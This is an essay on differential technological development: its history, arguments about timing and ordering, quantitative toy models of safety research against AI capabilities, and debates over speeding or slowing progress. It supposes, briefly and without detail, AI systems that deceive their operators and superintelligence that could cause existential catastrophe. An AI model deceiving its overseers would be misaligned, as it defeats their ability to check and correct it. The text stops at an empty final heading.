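# Differential technological development: speeding safety work relative to dangerous capabilities

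## What differential technological development means and where the idea came from

Differential technological development is a strategy for lowering the risk from new technology by changing the order in which inventions arrive. Its advocates try to speed up technologies that protect people and delay technologies that endanger them, so that the protection is ready first, or at least not long after. The strategy depends on relative timing. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and the protection against it in 2045, leaving the world exposed for five years. Bringing the protection forward to 2039 or delaying the danger until 2046 would close the gap. Bringing both forward by three years would not, because the world would still be exposed from 2037 to 2042.

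Burning coal and oil, for example, warms the climate, but both are too useful for most governments to forbid outright. Many governments have instead paid to speed up the development of solar panels, wind turbines and other low-emission technologies, which do the same job with less harm. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, take this as a sign that people can manage the timing of inventions, and propose a similar approach for synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, this might mean finding a reliable test for whether a system is deceiving its operators before anyone builds a system that could deceive them well.

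### Basic terms

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, such as writing software or designing a protein, and capabilities research aims to increase them. Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. If a coding model stops inserting security flaws into programs but otherwise performs as before, it has become safer without becoming more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and not the next. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI systems.

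Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The research organisation Forethought traces this idea to I. J. Good in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also design machines better than people do.

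### History of the idea

People pursued the strategy long before it had a name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg cites the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, as an early case. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. To make aggression impractical, they also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack.

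The name comes from *Existential Risks*, a March 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale. He surveyed the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cut short its potential, and considered what policy could do about them. His argument for the strategy started from the weakness of bans. If a technology promises large profits and requires neither rare materials nor big factories, one of the world's many independent powers will probably develop it. Bostrom thought an imperfect ban was good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be fatal for others, such as destructive nanobots, hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment.

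Governments and researchers have some power over how fast different technologies advance, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed using that power to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain.

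Bostrom's paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, a recommendation that reads strangely now. He reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the time between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make matters worse. He also wonders whether opinions just follow current worries, since in 2002 many people feared nanotechnology and fewer feared AI, and by 2024 this had reversed. Nielsen doesn't say Bostrom was wrong, and he finds it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to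 defend itself. But the reversal shows that people who fully accept the strategy can still draw opposite recommendations from it, depending on which technologies they consider dangerous.

Ten years later, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the strategy to AI. They recommended that progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. They thought a good outcome also depended partly on philosophy, especially on solving certain problems in decision theory (the study of rational choice) and value theory (the study of what is good) before anyone builds such a system. They therefore widened the strategy beyond technology to differential intellectual progress, which means prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. The essayist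 Brian Tomasik used the same term for a broader suggestion. He favoured advancing the social sciences and a cosmopolitan outlook relative to technology as a whole, because he thought technology tends, on average, to raise risk. Bostrom's original concept does not cover this suggestion because it only compares technologies with one another.

Michael Aird tried to organize the growing set of terms in a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis. He treated differential technological development as part of differential intellectual progress, which is itself part of differential progress. This broadest term means favouring risk-reducing developments of any kind over risk-increasing ones. Spreading democracy to a country that already knows about it would, if it lowers risk, count only as differential progress, because it takes political action more than new ideas. Aird also warned against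 treating any of these terms as a synonym for doing good. Handing out bednets is plausibly worthwhile just because it saves children's lives, whatever its effect on catastrophic risk. Delaying a very slightly risky technology that would have made many people better off could count as differential progress and still be a mistake.

Aird's nesting of the terms depends on a narrow sense of "technology". *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), notes that Bostrom's later writings use the word to include institutional designs, ideologies and concepts. In that broader sense, the narrowest of the terms means roughly the same as the widest. Bostrom's 2002 paper fits Aird's reading better, since it lists peace and international cooperation as developments outside technology.

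Bostrom returned to the strategy in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he applied it to the governance of AI and discussed it alongside what he calls the technological completion conjecture. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, this is the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that research and development do not cease. If the conjecture is true, no feasible technology can be kept out of the world forever unless research ends. The conjecture does not specify when each technology will arrive, and Bostrom goes on to consider which order would be best.

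In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) extended the principle to cover devastation that falls short of extinction. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world becomes far better at policing and international cooperation than it is now. He also argued that individual researchers and funders who care about the long run should apply the principle. For example, they should avoid laser isotope separation, which could let states enrich uranium with less energy and in smaller plants, and favour tools for monitoring disease outbreaks. He acknowledged that buying time helps when protection is on its way, but does not by itself solve the problem of a weapon that remains much easier to build than to counter even once technology has matured. For that problem, he turned to surveillance and global governance.

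Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, endorsed the strategy in a brief passage of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. He focused on speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which may lower the risk even if preventing a risky technology is too difficult.

Until then, the discussion had stayed within a small community. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) set out to bring it to scholars and officials who work on technology policy. They believed theirs was the first academic article to lay out the principle comprehensively. They emphasized that one technology can defend against another, make it safer or replace it, and they sorted technologies into four kinds on that basis. For the strategy to work in practice, they wrote, people must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change the timing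 of its arrival. They found that both are only "sometimes viable".

Sandbrink and colleagues also made their claims more modest between versions. An earlier abstract proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation, while the revised one offered a lens for generating policy options, which officials would then have to weigh on wider grounds. They had considered the names "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress" but kept the established term. The version published in *Science and Public Policy* in July 2024 uses "risk-sensitive innovation" instead.

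Muehlhauser and Salamon set safety against AI capabilities as a whole, but a recent variant counts some capabilities among the technologies to speed up. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a 2026 note from Forethought, distinguishes capabilities that carry major risks, such as those of a superintelligent agent with wide powers in the real world, from those that would help people manage risk. It proposes that any international AI project deliberately speed up the helpful ones, and suggests that doing so could be worth a little more risk from dangerous capabilities.

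### How it differs from neighbouring ideas

Bostrom offered the strategy as an alternative to opposing technology, though readers sometimes confuse the two. He meant it for people who wanted to slow all technological progress because they worried about existential risk. Technology lowers some risks and raises others, so he saw no sense in treating all of it alike. A complete halt would require inventors everywhere to stop work. If it somehow succeeded, Bostrom would count humanity's permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

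The strategy can include delaying or even halting a particular technology. Nielsen thinks the 2002 paper dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power has plausibly stopped or long delayed certain nuclear technologies by making them more expensive to develop, without any law against them. If so, public sentiment can reduce a technology's commercial potential, which Bostrom took as his starting point.

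People can also make the opposite mistake and confuse differential technological development with a general push for faster progress. Supporters of general progress point out that technological and economic progress has historically made people better off and better able to cope with trouble, and they conclude that more of it is the best goal. *Differential technological development*, a 2020 post on the EA Forum, contrasts the two approaches. Supporters of both can agree on a given project, such as a new vaccine, but they disagree about inventions that help attackers and defenders equally. An advocate of general progress welcomes these inventions like any others. Bostrom rated them neutral for security, except in the hands of countries "we identify as responsible", though he accepted that they might have other benefits. Nielsen nonetheless thinks the two camps are alike in assuming that the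 cure for technology is more technology, and in shifting power within society towards the people who understand and build it.

Differential technological development is broader than making one product safer. In their earlier abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues contrasted shaping individual technologies with their own approach, which looks across a whole portfolio for technologies that reduce the risks of others. The distinction is not always clear. Nielsen counts investment in aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials as clear examples of differential technological development, though both make particular products safer. A sensible test is whether the work changes what is available to a whole field, and when. Patching one company's chatbot to refuse one kind of request would not meet this test, but developing a training method that every AI developer can adopt before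 more capable systems arrive would.

For most of its history, the strategy interested mainly philosophers and a few funders, because the AI systems they had in mind seemed far off. By 2026, AI was helping to write the code for new AI systems, and leading companies increasingly talked about having an AI system design and build its successor. This recursive self-improvement would speed up capabilities research. It could also speed up safety research if developers used AI systems for it, so which advances first now depends on how a few companies use their AI systems. Dario Amodei, who heads one of these companies, Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether society has the maturity to wield the power it is about to receive. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose proposal appeared in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to delay superintelligence until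 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

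## Why the order in which technologies arrive can change the risk

Bostrom's case for influencing the order of inventions answers an objection that scientists often raise. Suppose an official proposes to cut funding for a research field because she worries about what it might produce. In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in *Differential technological development*, Bostrom expects researchers to reply that the cut is futile. If a technology is feasible, they argue, somebody somewhere will develop it, and the more powerful it promises to be, the more certain this becomes. Bostrom accepts much of this but denies that it makes policy pointless. His argument has four steps:

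1. If research continues, people will eventually develop nearly every important technology that is physically possible.
2. Governments, funders and researchers can still change when a technology arrives.
3. The harm a technology does depends partly on what else exists when it arrives, and on who develops it.
4. It is therefore worth trying to influence the order.

### The completion conjecture

Step 1, the technological completion conjecture, is false if taken literally. Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while civilisation has finite time and resources, so some fairly simple machines must remain unbuilt. He considers this objection uninteresting. The important question is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody in it wanted. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and engineers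 built helicopters a few centuries later. Examples like this prove little by themselves, because nobody keeps a list of the feasible ideas that people abandoned.

A better reason to believe the conjecture is what Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a harmful invention, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 88 percent, even though all of them mean well. Sharing information would lower that chance. The same effect helps protective technology, because a vaccine project that nineteen funders wrongly turn down will still go ahead if a twentieth pays for it.

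The conjecture is weakest for technologies that need large, visible facilities or that few people want. Governments may be able to prevent some of these permanently, and a lasting ban would then be better than changing the order in which technologies arrive. But the argument for influencing the order holds as long as there is a substantial chance that the dangerous technology will arrive, even if the conjecture is false.

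Believing the conjecture too readily can itself cause harm. Bostrom observes that researchers almost never call it futile to increase their funding, though the same logic would apply. He suspects self-serving bias, but also describes a calculation that even a fairly altruistic person might make. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to everyone. If others will develop it anyway, the harm will happen regardless, so the country might as well take the benefit. But if the others would have held back, the country causes a harm that could have been avoided.

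### Changing the dates

Some inventions arrive long after they become possible. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. According to Sandberg, the workshops of Babbage's own time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. In such cases the date depended on money and attention, so a funder could have changed it. In other cases several inventors reach the same result at about the same time because the necessary tools and the demand already exist, so stopping one inventor makes little difference.

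Frontier AI looks more like the second kind of case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks the date when superintelligence becomes possible may be hard to change much, because it depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. He expects company leaders and governments to have more control over how long they wait before deploying a system that already exists. Differential technological development is still possible when nobody can change the date a dangerous technology arrives, as long as people can speed up the protection against it.

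Even where people can change when technologies arrive, some orders may be impossible. A telegraph cannot come before electricity, and a safety measure may likewise depend on the dangerous technology it is meant to control. *Safety regulators*, a January 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the usual sequence with electricity. People first produced sparks they could not use, then wired their homes and suffered shocks and fires, and eventually had insulation and fuses that prevented most of the harm. The post recommends putting the safeguard in place before using the capacity it controls. A reader objected that people usually learn which safeguards they need from injuries. This is a serious objection for everyday hazards, which cause many small accidents to learn from. The reader doubted that the usual process works for rare and severe risks, and for those, people would have to use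 tests and foresight to learn which safeguards they need.

### What exists when a technology arrives

Sandberg uses vaccines to show why order matters. Chinese records document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that having vaccines first would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Someone would still have had to carry the vaccines across the Atlantic and give them to the people at risk.

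Quantum computers will be able to break most of today's encryption once they are fully developed. Cryptographers are designing replacement systems and trying to put them into use before that happens.

Safeguards can also lose much of their value if they come late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. By then the armed forces had established ways of handling the weapons and did not want to change them. They resented the locks, and according to Sandberg the introduction lagged for many years. Some of the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

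This part of the argument fails for a technology that is equally dangerous whatever else exists. Changing the order then only changes when the danger arrives, and whether later is better depends on the kind of risk.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid has a small chance of hitting Earth every year, so the risk over two centuries is about twice the risk over one. Step risk comes from making a transition once, such as creating the first superintelligence, however long the transition takes. Delay can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare, but it increases every state risk that the step would have ended.

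Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient. If the patient waits, a better surgeon might become available, but the disease could kill the patient first.

Delaying superintelligence allows more safety research but leaves people exposed for longer to other threats that a superintelligence could help defend against, so the effect on total risk depends heavily on how large those threats are. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence created that year would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. He put the total risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. If natural disasters were the only other threat,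 a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. Counting nuclear war and new technologies such as engineered pathogens would increase the risk added by delay. McAleese stresses that his guesses are very uncertain.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the two probabilities. Each extra year of waiting lowers the first probability by the background extinction rate, while that year's safety work raises the second. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the second rises by a larger proportion than the first falls.

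Suppose the background extinction rate is 0.1 percent a year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. When the launch risk is 5 percent, another year of work reduces it by half a percentage point, to 4.5 percent. Waiting that year adds only about a tenth of a point of background risk, so humanity should wait. When the launch risk is 1 percent, another year of work removes only a tenth of a point, which roughly equals the background risk added by waiting. In general, if the background rate is *d* and the launch risk falls at a rate *k*, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk equals *d*/(*d* + *k*), or about 1 percent here.

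The acceptable launch risk depends heavily on what people count as a harm of waiting. Bostrom considers only people alive today, for whom death from old age is a loss, as is death in a catastrophe. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which implies a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year. Using that background rate in the same formula raises the acceptable launch risk from 1 percent to about 20 percent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who also cares about future generations should not simply adopt the 20 percent figure, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing and ordinary deaths would not.

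In Bostrom's calculations, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. Fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch, whereas with very slow progress, waiting achieves little while people continue to die. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest delays, except that never launching is best in his model if the initial risk is very high and safety work barely reduces it.

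People also disagree about how dangerous the present state is. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group, reports that Bostrom judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The notes include a counterargument from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly all potential civilisations from getting that far. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a superintelligence that takes over and expands through space, because astronomers would expect to see that too. Other dangers would then deserve more weight, which makes waiting riskier. However, the obstacle may lie in the past, for example at the origin of life, in which case the lack of visible civilisations is not evidence about the dangers ahead.

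Some growth models go further and find that faster progress in general can lower total risk by shortening the vulnerable period.

### A small model of safety and capabilities

An invented example shows how delaying a dangerous AI capability compares with speeding up safety work. Suppose researchers gain 1 unit of safety knowledge a year and need 10 units to make the capability safe. If it arrives in 8 years, they will have only 8 units.

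| Case | Years until arrival | Safety units gained per year | Units ready on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Two-year delay | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Safety 25 percent faster | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Safety 25 percent faster, capabilities 5 percent faster | 7.6 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| Safety 5 percent faster, capabilities 10 percent faster | 7.3 | 1.05 | 7.6 |

Delaying the capability by two years or speeding up safety work by 25 percent closes the gap, but the delay adds two years of state risk and postpones whatever benefits the capability would bring. Faster safety work avoids both problems, though 25 percent more researchers may not produce 25 percent more progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two research teams can end up doing the same work, and making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Extra researchers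 help only as far as they can divide the problem into separate useful tasks.

Safety work can also speed up capabilities, which is called capability spillover. If it makes capabilities research 5 percent faster, the dangerous capability arrives after about 7.6 years instead of 8. By then, at 1.25 units a year, about 9.5 units of safety work are ready. The work is still worth doing, but it no longer closes the gap. Delaying the capability by a little under five months would close it.

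More generally, suppose extra work speeds up safety by a proportion *a* and capabilities by a proportion *b*. Researchers then learn (1 + *a*) times as fast but have only 1/(1 + *b*) times as long, so the amount they learn before the capability arrives is 8 × (1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*). This is more than 8 only when *a* is larger than *b*, so extra work raises safety at arrival only if it speeds up safety by a larger proportion than capabilities. The work in the last row of the table doesn't meet this condition, so it produces real safety knowledge but leaves the world less prepared than if nobody had done it.

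The percentages are relative to each field's total pace, which matters when one field is much larger than the other. If 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, all equally productive, a discovery that adds the equivalent of 100 people to each field doubles the pace of safety work but speeds up capabilities by only 1 percent. Even a large spillover can be acceptable in such a case, though the spillover from a real project is hard to estimate.

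The effect of a single discovery is easier to count in units, where one unit is a year of safety research. A discovery worth half a unit helps if it brings the dangerous capability forward by three months, because researchers lose only a quarter of a unit. If it brings the capability forward by nine months, they lose three-quarters of a unit and the world is less prepared.

The rule compares amounts of knowledge, which do not translate directly into risk. If each unit of safety knowledge removes a separate danger, 9.5 units are nearly as good as 10. But if safety depends on a complete method, 9.5 units may be little better than 8, because the method is still missing a part.

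The example also assumes that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it, because researchers could test the real system and perhaps use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid gains for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. If safety research in the example went four times as fast during a pause before deployment, researchers could gain the missing 2 units in six months instead of two years. This is why Bostrom often favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing just before deployment. However, his phases are assumptions, and the plan depends on someone pausing when competitors may be close behind.

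### Growth rates and remaining work

A project can pass the break-even test and still leave safety work far from finished when the capability arrives. Suppose the problem requires 30 units of safety work instead of 10, and the capability still arrives in 8 years. Making safety work 25 percent faster raises the amount finished by then from 8 units to 10, a third of what is needed. Even at three times the original pace, researchers would finish only 24 units. They would need to work 3.75 times as fast, or combine a smaller speedup with a delay in the capability. A project can also fail the test and still leave safety work finished in time. If only 2 units remain, researchers working at half the original pace will finish in four years, well before the capability arrives.

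To know whether protection will arrive first, people have to estimate how long the remaining work will take in each field. *Safety regulators* lists the ratio of progress rates and the ratio of remaining work as separate ways people have discussed the strategy. The ratio of progress rates is easier to measure because people can count papers, researchers or spending now, whereas estimating the remaining work requires knowing how hard the unsolved problems are.

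*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them as capability minus control. A widening gap need not be dangerous if existing safeguards have enough margin, while an unchanged gap may already be unsafe. Percentages can also mislead. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 110 while control rises from 20 to 24. Control has grown twice as fast in percentage terms, yet the gap has widened from 80 to 86. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap, like the units in this example, is a way of thinking about the problem that nobody can yet measure.

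### Risk compensation

People may respond to better protection by taking more risk, which would cancel some or all of the benefit. In the example, safety work that goes 25 percent faster takes 6.4 years instead of 8 to produce 8 units. If developers respond by releasing the dangerous capability at 6.4 years, the world is no better prepared than it would have been without the faster safety work.

But only a response this large would cancel the whole gain. If developers release the capability after seven years, 8.75 units are ready, and the safety work has still helped. The break-even rule also covers this behaviour, since *b* can include any acceleration caused by people feeling safer.

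Binder describes a more worrying version, in which different actors accept different levels of risk. A government that fears destruction in a war may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, then under the earlier formula it would be willing to launch a superintelligence at a risk of about 9 percent, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. Suppose the risk is 12 percent, so the government waits. If somebody then publishes a safety technique that cuts the risk to 8 percent, the government launches, even though the risk is still too high for humanity as a whole.

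Whether the technique did harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have launched about three years later, when ordinary safety progress had brought the risk down to 9 percent, the technique made the launch slightly safer. If those three years would have produced an agreement to keep every launch below 1 percent, publishing the technique made the launch much more dangerous. A technique can do this harm only if it brings the risk between the two thresholds. One that cut the risk below 1 percent would make the launch acceptable to everyone.

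Overconfidence makes matters worse. If the government believes the risk has fallen to 8 percent when it is still 12 percent, it will take a gamble it would have refused had it known the truth. Better safety tests could correct the mistake, but Bostrom points out that their value depends on whether decision-makers are willing to let the results change their decision.

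## Changing the direction of progress or changing its speed

A government that fears a dangerous invention can try to change which technologies arrive first, or it can try to speed up or slow down research as a whole. Even a complete halt to research would leave the world with nuclear weapons and laboratories that can modify viruses. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* therefore treats acceleration, differential technological development and a full stop as a choice between risks, and considers the balance open to debate.

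### The case for speed

Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled a society whose inventors can work on either ordinary goods or safety. Growth at first raises the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, because a larger economy involves more dangerous activity while people still care mostly about getting richer. Later, once people are rich, they move resources into safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the risk rise more quickly but also start falling sooner, which in the model improves humanity's chance of long-run survival.

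*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) explains that part of the argument needs no assumption about spending. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk is 0.1 percent a year. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10 percent. Doubling the pace cuts the time to 50 years and the total risk to about 5 percent. If technology stops advancing halfway through, the 0.1 percent yearly risk continues indefinitely, and the chance of surviving another 5,000 years is below 1 percent.

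If no level of technology is ever safe enough, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any pace, so faster progress cannot make it more likely but can make it happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stopping at a low level of risk could give civilisation a very long life expectancy. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 a year, a catastrophe would take 100,000 years on average. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* concluded that if risk is low today and will peak at a very high level, stopping might be better than continuing.

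In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more careful claim that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, though not necessarily unlimited. They allow that running many experiments at once may be disproportionately dangerous, in which case going faster than some safest speed adds risk (quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

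### Whether richer societies buy more safety

In the 2024 version, technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds, and the outcome depends on how much consumption people give up for safety. A planner chooses this amount optimally. Even an impatient planner who cares little about the distant future spends more on safety as society grows richer, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, and because they lose more if they die. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough that wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people grow richer.

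Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model starting in 1949, with risk at about 0.1 percent a year today and peaking around 2049. In this simulation, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A safety technology that cut the yearly risk by a tenth at every later date would raise it by nearly 3 points, provided people did not respond by spending less on safety. So even on assumptions that favour speed, a modest but lasting improvement in safety raises the chance of survival several times as much as a decade of general progress.

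Some evidence suggests that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to the rising share of research and spending that goes to health, the growing cost of complying with safety and environmental rules, and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. But while a person who pays for a heart operation gets the benefit herself, protection against extinction benefits everyone, including people not yet born, who cannot pay for it. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh, in a May 2026 lecture (Australian Treasury, 2026), gives this as a reason to expect markets and governments to spend too little on such protection.

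A further objection is that fear of rivals drives the development of dangerous technology however rich people are. Two wealthy countries may both want fewer missiles and still build more. Carl Shulman raised this objection in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a post presenting the original draft. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. They reply that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of growing richer sooner.

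For AI, the delay before greater wealth leads to more safety spending may matter even more. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually discuss the next 20 to 100. At 2 percent growth, incomes take 35 years to double. If superintelligence arrives in ten years, most of the extra safety spending that growth would pay for will come too late.

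### Large groups, small groups and AI

Clancy offers another argument for speed, which does not rely on rising incomes. New capabilities are expensive at first, so governments and large companies get them years before small groups do. Most people do not want to cause mass death, so those who do will tend to be in small groups with older technology. Faster science widens the gap between what defenders and attackers can use.

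His model uses five quantities:

- *s* is the share of capabilities that are safe, meaning useful for defence.
- *o* is the share that are offensive.
- *g* is the yearly growth rate of the stock of capabilities.
- *T* is the number of years by which small groups lag large ones.
- *x* is the share of the remaining gap that AI closes for small groups.

Count everything a large group can do as 1. A small group can do what large groups could do *T* years ago, which is 1/(1 + *g*)^*T*. AI then gives it a share *x* of the difference, which brings its total to (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*. Since large groups defend and small groups attack, the ratio of safe to offensive capability is

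(*s*/*o*) / ((1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*).

Clancy's appendix prints 1 in place of the final *x*, but his definitions give *x*. With a lag of 20 years, the ratio comes to these multiples of *s*/*o*:

| Yearly growth in capabilities | No help from AI (*x* = 0) | AI closes half the gap (*x* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 2 percent | 1.49 | 1.20 |

Doubling the growth rate improves the ratio by 22 percent without AI, but by only 9 percent when AI closes half the gap. If AI closed the whole gap, the growth rate would not affect the ratio.

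The same formula shows what steering could achieve. If 10 percent of all capabilities are offensive and the rest are safe, reducing the offensive share to about 9.3 percent would improve the ratio as much as doubling the growth rate of science does when AI closes half the gap. Preventing AI systems from passing advanced capabilities to small groups would do slightly more. At 1 percent growth, it would raise the multiple from 1.10 to 1.22, or 11 percent.

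But a better ratio does not guarantee a safer world, because faster science also increases the number of offensive capabilities, and a single engineered virus may be enough for a catastrophe. In the model, large groups only defend, but governments have run biological weapons programmes and large companies own the most capable AI systems.

### The case for going slowly

Moving through a dangerous period quickly lowers state risk but may not lower step risk. The economist Charles Jones has compared invention to Russian roulette, with each new technology another pull of the trigger. In this analogy, only stopping changes the total risk, and the speed of the pulls makes no difference.

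Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend this to cases where speed does matter. Suppose research goes twice as fast and so takes half as long. If the yearly risk also doubles, total risk stays the same. If the yearly risk quadruples, perhaps because laboratories skip tests, total risk doubles. If it rises by only 41 percent, total risk falls by about 29 percent. Good safety policy makes speed helpful in more cases, mainly where one measure can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't work this way because every laboratory has to buy its own.

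In his 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, Jones also asked how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article that itself favours speed, summarises the paper. Jones concludes that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer.

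An invented example shows why longer life could justify more risk than greater wealth. Let a person's wellbeing each year be 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is her consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. If *c* is 5, her wellbeing is 0.8, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 1. She would accept at most a 20 percent chance of death for that gain, because an 80 percent chance of 1 is worth the same to her as 0.8 for certain. If AI instead doubled her remaining years at her present income, she would accept up to a 50 percent chance. Counting future generations would lower both figures.

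Moving slowly can also help people discover whether a technology is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies two ways of finding out: learning by doing, in which people use the technology more widely and see what happens, and learning by waiting, in which evidence comes in over time without wider use. Learning by doing risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

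Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 10 a year and a 20 percent chance of causing harm worth 30 a year, and nobody can reduce its use once it has spread. Over ten years, the choices have these expected values:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Full use at once | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then full use | 18 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then use it only if safe | 72 |
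| Use it at a tenth of full scale for a year, learn the truth, then expand only if safe | about 67 |

Delaying a technology does far more good than harm if people learn during the delay whether it is harmful, but makes matters slightly worse if they learn nothing. If the harm shows up only in use, waiting will not reveal it, and a small trial is the better choice, even though some of the harm may be impossible to undo.

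Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They assume that the company may know more than the regulator and be more willing to take risks. The company can still go more slowly than the cap allows, and they prove that when it does, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. No other policy does better in the worst case. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later, which matters because companies may ignore a rule they expect to be dropped.

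Waiting becomes even more valuable if people use the time to make the technology safe. The same result holds when a harmful technology can become harmless over time, even if this gets harder once it is widely used. But the proof does not establish how fast is too fast for any real technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm.

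### What delay costs

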